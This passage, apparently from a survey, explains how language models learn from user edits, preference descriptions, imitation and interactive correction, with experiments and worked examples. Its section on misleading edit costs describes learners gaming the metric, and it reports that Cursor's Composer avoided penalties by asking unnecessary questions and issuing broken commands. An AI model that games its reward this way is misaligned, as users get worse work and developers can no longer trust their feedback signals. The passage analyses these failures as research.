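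The design favours improved texts, because the same expert writes them and defines the utility. A learner given improved texts trains on samples from the policy that the evaluation rewards, while one given comparisons trains only on its own writing. DPO raises the probability of whichever text is labelled "preferred", so even a mislabelled pair can move the learner towards the expert's way of writing. This may explain part of the tolerance to noise. When Lena accidentally makes an email worse, her mistake doesn't help the learner in this way.

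The comparison also measures the amount of feedback by the number of pairs, not by the time people spend producing them. Rewriting a summary takes longer than choosing between two, although Tucker and colleagues point out that the extra effort doesn't matter if users would have edited the text anyway.

### What has to be true of the user

CoRLL uses only the preference. To find out when imitation or the edit cost would work better, Misra and colleagues model the user as a probability distribution *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*), the chance that she turns draft *y* into *y′*. They make two assumptions about this distribution.

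The first is the *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

The policy $\pi_\star$ minimizes expected editing plus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. If it writes an email with an exact date ten times as often as the same email with a vague one, users must be ten times as likely to change the vague version into the exact one as to do the reverse. Users may sometimes make a text worse, as long as they improve it more often.

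The balance equation implies that pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a text with a lower expected edit cost has a higher utility. The fact that the model wrote only one of the two texts therefore does not make DPO unsuitable for these pairs.

The second assumption is that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma_{\min}$ of turning it into the best text in a single edit. $\gamma_{\min}$ is high for a thorough editor and low for one who fixes one thing at a time. Together, the assumptions imply that editing reduces the distance between the system's outputs and the best policy to at most $1-\gamma_{\min}$ times its original value. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.5, edits with $\gamma_{\min}=0.8$ leave a distance of at most 0.1, while edits with $\gamma_{\min}=0.1$ may leave as much as 0.45.

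This remaining distance limits imitation. A model trained on edited texts learns to write like them, so more edited texts can't take it beyond what the users achieved. Misra and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more data. The second doesn't, and it depends on $1-\gamma_{\min}$ and on how far the original drafts were from the best policy.

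DPO has no permanent error under these assumptions. For an error of at most ε, it is enough to have a number of edits of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{PREF}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V_{\max})^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The *coverage coefficient* $C_{\text{PREF}}$ is small if the logged pairs are informative about every policy that the learner might choose, and large if some of those policies write texts quite unlike anything in the log. $V_{\max}$ limits how far a policy's probabilities can move from the reference model's, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is nearly flat far from zero. Raising $V_{\max}$ from 2 to 5 multiplies the required number of edits by about 250. DPO can therefore overcome partial edits in theory, but it may need an impractical amount of data to do so.

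Learning from the cost doesn't require the balance equation. The number of edits it needs depends on how complicated the cost function is and on a second coverage coefficient, the average of $(\pi_\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the reference model's outputs. This coefficient is large when the reference model hardly ever writes the best emails, since the log then contains little evidence about their cost. The method works best when the cost function is simple and the reference model already produces good texts now and then. However, computing the pessimistic cost is impractical in general, and Misra and colleagues didn't run this method in their experiments.

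### Thorough editors and partial editors

In these experiments, the language model Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. It edited summaries and emails by Llama 3.1 8B according to hidden preferences, in tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues. The *strong user* applied every preference on the list, while the *weak user* applied a random selection of them in each edit. The same final text would satisfy both users' preferences, but each of the weak user's edits makes less progress towards it. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each user.

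They then tested every model for 200 rounds with the strong user. In the table, a cost of 0.50 means one change for every two words or punctuation marks in the draft. The cost can exceed 1 if the user has to add a lot of text.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits | Largest gap to the best method |
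|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| SFT and DPO in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitation worked less well with partial edits, as the theory predicts. In summarisation, SFT nearly halved the cost when trained on the strong user's edits but barely reduced it when trained on the weak user's. The 0.93 figure is uncertain because it varied by about 0.19 across three runs. When Llama 3.3 70B played the test user instead, SFT on the weak user's edits reduced the cost from 0.86 to 0.77, so partial edits still helped somewhat.

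The theory doesn't explain why DPO did worse than no training on the strong user's summaries. Its guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on how thorough the user is, yet the cost was 1.08 with the strong user's edits and 0.83 with the weak user's. Part of the problem was that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetitions before testing. DPO's objective depends only on the difference between two probabilities, so a model can satisfy it without making either text likely.

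Adding the SFT objective counteracts this, because it directly rewards the model for giving the edited text a high probability. The combined objective is $\ell_{\text{PREF}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{SUP}}$, where λ sets the weight of imitation. This combination gave by far the best summaries, but on emails with the weak user's edits it did worse than DPO alone, perhaps because the value of λ was poor.

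The last method in the table chooses among the models from the three other training methods while the system is in use, treating the choice as a bandit problem. In each round, it picks the model with the lowest score, which is the model's average edit cost so far minus a bonus for models that have rarely been tried. This is the only method in the experiments that used the edit cost to guide the system's behaviour. A few dozen edits may be enough to choose among three language models but too few to retrain one.

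The two combinations had almost the same worst-case gap, 0.161 for the joint objective and 0.159 for switching, a difference well within the variation between runs. The same two methods had the smallest gaps with the other test user. Switching always does somewhat worse than using the best model from the start, because it has to try the worse models before it can reject them. A developer who already knows which model is best should use that one.

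### Writers and annotators who edit for a living

The simulated users in these studies either follow a fixed list or sample from an expert model, whereas people bring judgment, habits and limited patience. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and edited by professionally trained writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph was also scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing, so the edits could train a reward model on pairs, scores or both.

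The test set for the reward models was 4,729 judgments of which of two texts was better written. A small model trained on both scores and pairs was right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for scores alone and 68% for pairs alone. With a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, training on pairs worked better than training on scores alone, which did no better than guessing. Neither kind of data was therefore consistently better. GPT-4o without special training was right only 41% of the time, largely because it preferred machine-written text to text by people.

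The reward model's 74% accuracy may partly reflect an ability to recognise machine writing, since the better paragraph in its training data was always one that a person had revised. Nearly a quarter of the judgments came from a set where the model was right 99.8% of the time, and a commercial detector of AI-written text scored 100% on the same set. The model was right about 67% of the time when people had written both texts, and 51% of the time on ratings by ordinary internet users.

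Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained language models to find and rewrite weak phrases as the writers had done, generated 20 revisions of each draft, and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the chosen revision, a random revision and the original draft. The average ranks were 1.58 for the chosen revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the original. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than a point.

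When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits one by one, the reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model had been trained only on fully edited paragraphs and untouched drafts. This is evidence that text can improve gradually under editing, as coactive learning assumes, at least when the editors are experts.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of paid annotators comment on a model's responses and a separate group edit the responses based on those comments. This produced 14,461 edited responses, covering general topics, science, programming and tasks in languages other than English. The researchers left out responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, which had no room for improvement, or not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite. A large set of edits may therefore contain few corrections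 of the worst outputs.

Some annotators ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought necessary. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same responses lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' incentives, because deleting text is less work than writing it. A learner that treated every edit as an improvement would have learned a preference for short answers from those incentives.

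Wang and colleagues used the data to train a model that edits other models' responses. After imitation alone, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when clear faults were pointed out in the comments. Human edits keep most of the original words, so a model can predict most of the edited text correctly by copying the draft. They then collected pairs of a good edit and either a bad edit or no edit, trained a reward model on them, and continued training the editing model with reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying. Quality changed little, rising from 86.4 to 87.0 on a test with difficult questions and falling from 64.4 to 62.8 on a test with easy ones.

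They also trained a version of the editing model without the comments. On the difficult questions, its edits lowered the responses' score from 85.0 to 84.5. The comments on what was wrong evidently helped the model learn something more useful from the same edits.

### When the editor knows more than the system

Imitation is also harder when users' edits draw on information that the system lacks. The clinical notes that Jeong and colleagues studied contained many such edits, but the notes aren't public, so they built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital stays for their training experiments. Language models drafted a summary of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the draft to match the content and style of a summary written by a clinician, so the details it added came from real clinicians.

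Researchers trained three small language models to imitate edited clinical summaries. The models covered more of what clinicians had considered important, but also made more claims that the patient's records didn't support. The accuracy score of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

The remedy was to undo some edits before training. Another program split each revision into separate changes, checked each against the records, and restored the original wording wherever a clinical change lacked support. After training on the filtered edits, the models kept much of their improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Eight nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten patients. For eight of the patients, they judged the untrained model's summaries better supported than those from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, they judged the summaries from the model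 trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

Filtering depends on an imperfect program. On summaries from one of the three models, its judgments of whether a change had support matched clinicians' judgments 78% of the time. Its judgments of whether a change was a personal preference or generally useful matched experts' only 52% of the time. Jeong and colleagues trained only by imitation, but DPO on the unfiltered pairs would presumably have a similar problem, since it also raises the probability of an edited text relative to the draft.

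### Learning from code suggestions in use

Companies with enough users can get feedback from them instead of from annotators. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its *Tab* model on what programmers do with its suggestions. The model predicts their next change as they type, and they press a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

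Accepting a suggestion resembles an empty edit, and ignoring it is a rejection that shows no alternative. The feedback is therefore a score, which makes the choice of numbers important. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

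The model should therefore make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones elsewhere in the code. An alternative is to train a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot had a filter in 2022 that used 11 features, such as whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each suggestion and hid any that scored below 15%.

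The training method needs suggestions from the current model, because reactions to an older model's suggestions give a biased estimate of how to improve the new one. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and takes the next training step, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests was the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main change was that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

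In a post from March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor describes a similar system for Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to a program on its own. One measure of success is whether the agent's changes remain in the code, which is close to an edit cost. In a controlled comparison between versions, the changes persisted 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Producing a new version took about five hours. All these figures come from Cursor, and none measures whether the resulting programs were better.

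### How a low edit cost can mislead

Editing takes users time, so fewer edits can suggest a better system, although users may also leave a text alone for reasons other than its quality.

Lena may leave a bad draft unedited because it is too tedious to fix. Suppose the assistant can write her one of two drafts. The first has a single wrong word, which she always corrects, so the expected number of changes is one. The second is muddled throughout and needs 30 changes, but she has the patience to make them only one time in fifty. Otherwise she gives up and phones Ms Okafor, and the log contains an empty edit. The expected number of changes for the muddled draft is 30/50, or 0.6, so a learner that minimises edits will choose it.

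This failure can't show up in the theory of Misra and colleagues, because the theory defines the best policy by its low edit cost. It can't show up in their experiments either, because the weak user ignores some preferences at random, however bad the draft is, and never gives up on one for needing too much work.

She may also fail to notice a mistake. If the assistant writes "Wednesday" and Lena overlooks it, a serious error adds nothing to the cost, while the harmless pleasantry she deletes adds seven. The Levenshtein distance counts word changes regardless of meaning. A learner could then lower its cost by making errors harder to see. SFT and DPO would also treat the wrong date as part of a good email.

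Dividing by the length of the draft creates another loophole, because the learner can lower the cost by adding filler. Lena's partial edit had a cost of 0.32 because she made 11 changes to 34 words. If the draft had contained another 34 words of filler that she didn't bother to delete, the same 11 changes would have had a cost of 0.16. Without the division, the learner would have a reason to write less, because she would have less to change.

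An assistant can avoid edits by producing nothing, so Cursor's reward for Tab has to include a bonus for accepted suggestions. A model trained only to avoid rejections would suggest nothing. Models can also avoid penalties in less obvious ways. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, Composer learned to put off changing code by asking unnecessary questions, and to issue broken commands that spared it a negative reward.

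## Turning edits into a written description of what the user wants

Misra and colleagues fine-tune a model on edits, so what it learns goes into its weights, where the user can't read it. Gao and colleagues leave the weights unchanged. Instead, a language model compares each draft with the edited version and writes a short description of what the user seems to prefer, such as "informal, no closing". The assistant adds this description to its prompt when a similar request arrives.

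They chose a written description partly because training a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive, and partly because fine-tuning can undo the safety guarantees a developer established by testing the original model. The description also lets the user see and change what the assistant has concluded about her.

### From an edit to a description

Their framework, *PRELUDE*, assumes that a hidden preference drives the user's edits, and that an assistant that knew this preference would need the fewest edits. Their algorithm, *CIPHER*, tries to find the preference by repeating five steps:

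1. Convert the new request into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and find the *k* past requests with the closest vectors.
2. Retrieve the descriptions stored with those requests. If *k* is more than 1, ask the language model to merge them into one short phrase.
3. Write a draft with this phrase in the prompt.
4. Receive the user's version and calculate the edit cost.
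5. If the cost is above a small threshold, ask the language model which preference would explain the changes, and store its answer with the vector. Otherwise, store the phrase from step 2 again.

The threshold is there because a language model comparing two nearly identical texts would infer that the user has no preferences, when in fact the draft had already satisfied them.

### One edit and two descriptions

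Suppose that the assistant drafts another email for Lena:

> Dear Ms Okafor, I hope you are well. The final chapter will reach you on Thursday. Please do not hesitate to contact me with any questions. Kind regards, Lena

She deletes the first and third sentences. At least two descriptions explain this edit. Description A is "short and direct, with no pleasantries", and description B is "leaves out pleasantries when the reader is waiting for information". A week later, she asks for an email telling Tom, a colleague whose father has died, that he doesn't need to hurry back to work.

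| Description in the prompt | Possible draft |
|---|---|
| A | Dear Tom, There is no need to hurry back to work. Kind regards, Lena |
| B | Dear Tom, I was so sorry to hear about your father. Please take all the time you need. We will manage the survey until you are back. Kind regards, Lena |

Both descriptions could also be wrong. Perhaps Lena had spoken to Ms Okafor on the phone that morning, so the pleasantries would have sounded odd. The language model has to give some explanation, so it may attribute to Lena a reason she never had.

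CIPHER's prompt favours description A. It calls for a short phrase giving the user's "generic preference" in style and formatting, with the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". Such a phrase can include little about the situation and nothing about the purpose.

Retrieval offers some protection, since an email about a bereavement has little in common with one about a report. But CIPHER always retrieves the nearest past requests, however distant they are, and in the first few rounds it retrieves all of them. If Lena notices that the email to Tom is cold and rewrites it, the assistant can store a description of a warmer style for such occasions. If she sends it unread, the edit cost is zero, so CIPHER stores description A again, this time for a condolence email. Unlike the preference perceptron, it treats the lack of an edit as approval.

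### Summaries and emails for a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents per task. The documents to summarize came from five sources and those for the email task from four, and each source had its own hidden preference. For example, summaries of news articles had to be playful stories for young children, and summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief bullet points. The assistant didn't know which source a document came from.

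GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first judged whether the draft satisfied the hidden preference, then revised it only if it did not. Without the first stage, it rewrote even suitable drafts. Gao and colleagues considered its edits high quality and published examples. They also gave the assistant the true preferences to check that the tasks rewarded knowing them, and editing fell by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails. They did not compare GPT-4's edits with people's edits, an omission that Jeong and colleagues criticise.

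The table shows the average number of tokens the simulated user changed per document and how often the inferred description matched the true preference.

| Method | Edits per summary | Edits per email | Matches, summaries | Matches, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 | – | – |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 290 | 134 | 23% | 24% |
| Five past edits in the prompt | 193 | 162 | – | – |
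| Five past edits, with the model stating a preference first | 204 | 121 | 23% | 30% |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 165 | 50 | 48% | 47% |
| True preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. It used 300,000 tokens for the summaries, compared with 800,000 for putting past edits in the prompt. Using a single description for all documents produced worse summaries than no learning at all, presumably because a style that suits a children's story is wrong for a list of bullet points.

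A description counted as a match if its wording was closer to the true preference for that source than to the preferences for the other sources. Random guessing would match 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails. The test is lenient, because a description can pass while missing most of what the user wants. The most common failure was an incomplete description, which often left out that summaries should be brief or address the reader as "you". Merging also made descriptions vaguer, for instance by reducing "second-person narrative" to "narrative". Preferences for one source also seem to have carried over to others. Late in one run, the description for film reviews was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity", although the simulated user had never wanted whimsical reviews.

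CIPHER greatly reduced editing on emails, but it can't have done so by matching each email to its proper context. Only 25–27% of the past requests it retrieved for emails came from the right source, which is about what random retrieval would achieve. One possible explanation for the reduction is that CIPHER stores a description again whenever it leads to few edits, so a phrase that is acceptable for most emails can spread through its memory.

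Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people, both on summaries. Seven people preferred CIPHER's summary to one based on past edits in 11 of 15 pairs, but preferred it to one based on the true preference only about a quarter of the time. Three other people edited a mix of 20 summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those based on the true preference. The experimenters told everyone which style to look for, so neither test shows that CIPHER can infer what a person wants.

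### Testing a description before storing it

CIPHER never checks whether its description would have produced the user's text. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues added this check in *PREDICT* (2024) and developed it further in *PROSE*, a method introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025). The language model writes a new text from its current description, compares the result with the user's, and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "short" and "no pleasantries", rates from −2 to +2 how well each of the user's relevant past texts supports each part, and deletes parts whose average rating is too low.

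Averaging can hide exceptions. Suppose two of Lena's business emails each support "no pleasantries" with a score of +2, and her letter to Tom contradicts it with −2. If the three were stored together, the average would be 0.67, above PREDICT's threshold of 0.25, so PREDICT would keep the preference and still apply it to condolences. The writing experiments avoided this problem by treating each type of text as the work of a separate, known user.

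Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also built a new set of tasks, *PLUME*, because they found several faults in PRELUDE's. Four of the five summary styles included "short", "brief" or "concise", and some preferences, such as "clear", matched what a language model does anyway. Once the simulated user accepted a draft, there was no reward for improving it further. They also argue that a draft influences the person who edits it. In PLUME, the user, simulated by GPT-4o, therefore writes each text from scratch, so the learner receives demonstrations instead of edits.

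Language models judged both the texts and the descriptions. Text scores range from −2 to +2, and description scores use a five-point scale on which even the true preferences score only 3.87. All figures are averages over four language models.

| Method | How well the texts fit the preferences | How close the description is to them |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| CIPHER, retrieving one description | 0.14 | 1.44 |
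| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Past texts in the prompt | 1.37 | – |
| PROSE and past texts | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 3.87 |

About two thirds of PROSE's advantage over CIPHER came from better-worded prompts, and the rest from repeated revision and checking. Using past texts without any description worked even better than PROSE, except when GPT-4o was the learner, where PROSE was slightly ahead. Past texts were best at conveying form, as in "write in the style of a tweet", and descriptions were best at conveying tone, as in "be sharply critical". Sixteen people compared outputs and preferred those produced using both to those produced using past texts alone 69% of the time.

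PROSE produced much better texts than CIPHER, but its descriptions of what users wanted were hardly any more accurate. A model can imitate a user well even when its description of the user's preferences is wrong. For example, when a user wanted tweets, the learner tended to infer rules about emojis and hashtags. Those rules may work for the next summary but fail when the user wants a tweet without either.

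### What changes when people do the editing

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. They compared three assistants. One kept a running list of inferred preferences, another had the last five edits in its prompt, and the third didn't learn. None used retrieval.

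With simulated users, both learning assistants improved after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, the assistant that used past edits showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The assistant with the running list did improve, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result because only eight people remained in that group, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. When people edited summaries for children, the results averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o.

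The inferred descriptions reflected this poorly. One correctly noted that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it gave no target length, so later summaries weren't shorter. The descriptions also rarely explained which parts people removed or why.

The study used small groups and simplified algorithms, so it is weak evidence against the method. It is better evidence that simulated users make the problem too easy, because GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's. Of the 46 participants who finished in a plausible time, the experimenters excluded 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, though a real assistant would have to learn from such users too.

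People also leave much of a draft's style in place even when the style matters to them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until they sounded like their own writing. Editing moved the texts towards each person's unassisted style, as measured by a program, but they remained closer to the model's style. Participants still thought the edited texts represented their style as well as what they had written alone. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers who had to edit a paragraph until it reflected their opinion made far fewer and smaller changes than the researchers expected.

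A description based on edits will therefore miss habits the user would have shown when writing from scratch. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) uses existing writing samples instead. It extracts a profile with fields for features such as sentence length and hedging, then revises drafts to fit it without changing the facts. However, if people are content with the edited text, their unassisted style may not be what they want from an assistant.

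### Preferences that apply too widely

An overgeneral description can make answers omit critical information as well as change their tone. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five language models questions about 100 everyday decisions, with or without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Without the note, 4–16% of answers left out a critical item, such as a safety warning. With it, 12–64% did, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Programs asked the questions and judged the answers. The note was an explicit preference rather than one inferred from edits, but description A would put much the same instruction in the prompt.

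Cahyono also let the models write their own notes after a conversation in which the user mentioned being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually recorded this as a general trait. The effect on later answers was smaller, and it was clear for only one model when the baseline was the same conversation without the remark.

One remedy is to ask the model, before it sees the description, to list what the user must know. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than simply telling the model not to omit it. It would protect the facts in Lena's emails, though not their tone.

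Other systems try to record where a preference applies:

- The prompts in *DoubleAgents* (2025) ask for a summary of each edit together with its situation, for example that the user changed the closing to "Thanks" when first contacting someone about available dates.
- *Promptile* (2026) gives a stored preference lower priority in situations where the user often removes it.
- *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) treats each description as a hypothesis and revises it after every session, although it learns from an assistant's use of software tools, not from edits.

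*PairPref* (2026) tests this ability with pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same valid preference, but the assistant should apply the preference in only one of them.

The user can also correct the description. Lena could open the assistant's memory, find "no pleasantries" and add "except in personal letters", which she couldn't do with model weights. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested how well people do this, and people may not know what drives their own choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people when they would want help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions from their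 stated preferences were right 57.7% of the time, and predictions from their behaviour 61.3%. The difference is small and the study wasn't about style, but it suggests that the assistant might learn more by showing Lena both emails to Tom than by asking her which description is correct.

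## Demonstrations of the whole task and takeovers during it

An email that Lena writes from scratch can show habits that her edits never would. The simplest way to learn from such a demonstration is to copy it. In *behaviour cloning*, the teacher does the task while the system records each situation and her action in it. The learner then trains to predict the action from the situation. SFT is behaviour cloning for text, where the situation is the words so far and the action is the next word.

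Training is ordinary prediction. The difficulty comes when the learner starts to act, because its actions determine which situations it meets next.

### Small errors that compound

Suppose a person records several laps of a kart race, always driving near the middle of the track. A learner predicts her steering almost perfectly on those recordings, but on its own lap it turns slightly too far left and ends up near the edge. She never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the learner's next action may take it further off course.

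Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on this effect. Suppose the task has *H* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the situations that the *teacher* reaches. If *J* is the expected total cost, π the learner's policy and $\pi_E$ the teacher's, then

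$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *H* comes from the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can spoil.

In the worst case, costs really do grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time from the item before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, and it errs with probability ε. In use it sees its own previous output, so after one error it stays wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. The expected number of wrong items is

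$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Wrong items if errors had no after-effects | Expected wrong items | Classical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.86 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Lengthening the sequence from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the number of wrong items by 3.6. At 100 steps, a program that looked 99% accurate in training gets more than a quarter of the sequence wrong.

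### A loss that weakens the dependence on length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the growth in error with the square of the task length comes from the choice of loss. Theorists had long attributed this growth to learning from recordings alone. The older analyses count how often the learner's action differs from the teacher's. Foster and colleagues analyse the *logarithmic loss*, which SFT already uses. Minimising it maximises the probability of the teacher's actions.

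With *n* demonstrations and |Π| possible policies, the learner's shortfall in total reward relative to the demonstrator falls from order $H^2\log|\Pi|/n$ to order $H\log|\Pi|/n$. A task twice as long then needs twice as many demonstrations for the same shortfall, instead of four times as many under the older analysis. If the range of the total reward doesn't depend on the task's length, as when only final success counts, *H* disappears from the bound.

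The improvement is possible because the log-probabilities of the steps sum to the log-probability of the whole trajectory, so the logarithmic loss limits how often the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in the task. Counting errors one step at a time does not provide this limit, because the steps of a trajectory depend on one another.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using trained programs as the experts. The gap between learner and expert did not widen as they made the tasks longer.

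The result has conditions that a human teacher may not meet. The learner's set of policies must contain the teacher's own, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step. The teacher must also always act the same way in the same situation. If her actions vary at random, the square can come back, and no algorithm can avoid it in general. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, letting the learner question the teacher while it acts brings no general advantage over learning from the recordings. They think the advantage people report in practice probably exists, and that the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

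### Asking the teacher about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known interactive method, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"). It works as follows:

1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let this policy do the task, and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what she would have done in each of them.
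4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

If the learner drifts to the edge of the track in step 2, the next dataset includes examples of steering back from there. The teacher may also act part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

The guarantee replaces one factor of *H* with a number *u*. This is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts perfectly well by her own standards from then on:

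$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+uH\varepsilon+\text{a constant}$$

With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and *u* = 5, the middle term is 5, compared with 100 for cloning. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the attempt, as on a cliff road, *u* is as large as *H* and there is no improvement. The two error rates also differ, because ε in DAgger covers the situations that the learner causes, which are more varied than the teacher's and may be harder to get right.

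In the kart experiment, a person supplied the correct steering for each image of the game. The learner was a linear controller, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly identical. DAgger's policy almost never left the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. A linear controller probably can't represent a person's steering exactly. If it can't, the result of Foster and colleagues doesn't apply here, so the two findings don't conflict.

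In a second experiment, the teacher was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a Mario trained only to imitate it would stand still until time ran out if he ended up right against one. The Mario trained with DAgger met this situation during training and learned to get unstuck. He covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long.

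DAgger improved less on cloning when a mistake affected little of what came next. Ross and colleagues also trained programs to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the guess for the previous letter as a clue. The program trained by cloning, which was always given the correct previous letter in training, got 83.6% of the letters right, and the one trained with DAgger got 85.5%.

### From labels to takeovers

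Step 3 is awkward for a person because she has to say how she would steer a kart that doesn't respond to her. In *human-gated DAgger*, she instead watches the learner, takes control when something goes wrong, and then hands it back. The system records what she does while in control.

In a takeover, the teacher demonstrates part of the task, starting from a situation the learner created. The takeover is also a correction, because the teacher changes what the learner is doing. A full demonstration rarely includes such a situation, because a competent teacher doesn't often get into trouble.

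Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, make the connection formal with one algorithm for many kinds of feedback. The teacher has a hidden cost $C_t(a)$ for each action in round *t*. The learner can't observe it, so the designer converts whatever the teacher does into a *pseudo-loss* $\Delta_t(a)$, a stand-in that also gives every action a number. For example:

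- If the teacher shows an action, it gets a loss of 0 and all the others get 100.
- If she chooses between two actions, the loss is lower for actions that resemble her choice and higher for those that resemble the other.
- If she says "avoid the doors", actions that stay further from the doors than the learner's own get 0 and the rest get 100.
- If she does nothing, there is no loss and no update.

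Any standard online learning method can then reduce the sum of these losses. To connect the stand-in with the hidden cost, Schmittle and colleagues borrow the α-informative assumption from coactive learning. Let $a_t$ be the learner's action, $a_t^*$ the best one and $\hat a_t$ the one with the lowest pseudo-loss. They assume that

$$\alpha\bigl(C_t(a_t)-C_t(a_t^*)\bigr)\le C_t(a_t)-C_t(\hat a_t)\le \Delta_t(a_t)-\Delta_t(\hat a_t)$$

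The first inequality is that assumption, written with costs instead of utilities. The second means the pseudo-loss is steep enough to cover the improvement, which the designer can ensure by scaling up the pseudo-loss. If some set of weights fits all the feedback almost perfectly, the total pseudo-loss grows at most like √*T* over *T* rounds, so total regret grows at most like √*T*/α, whatever form the feedback took.

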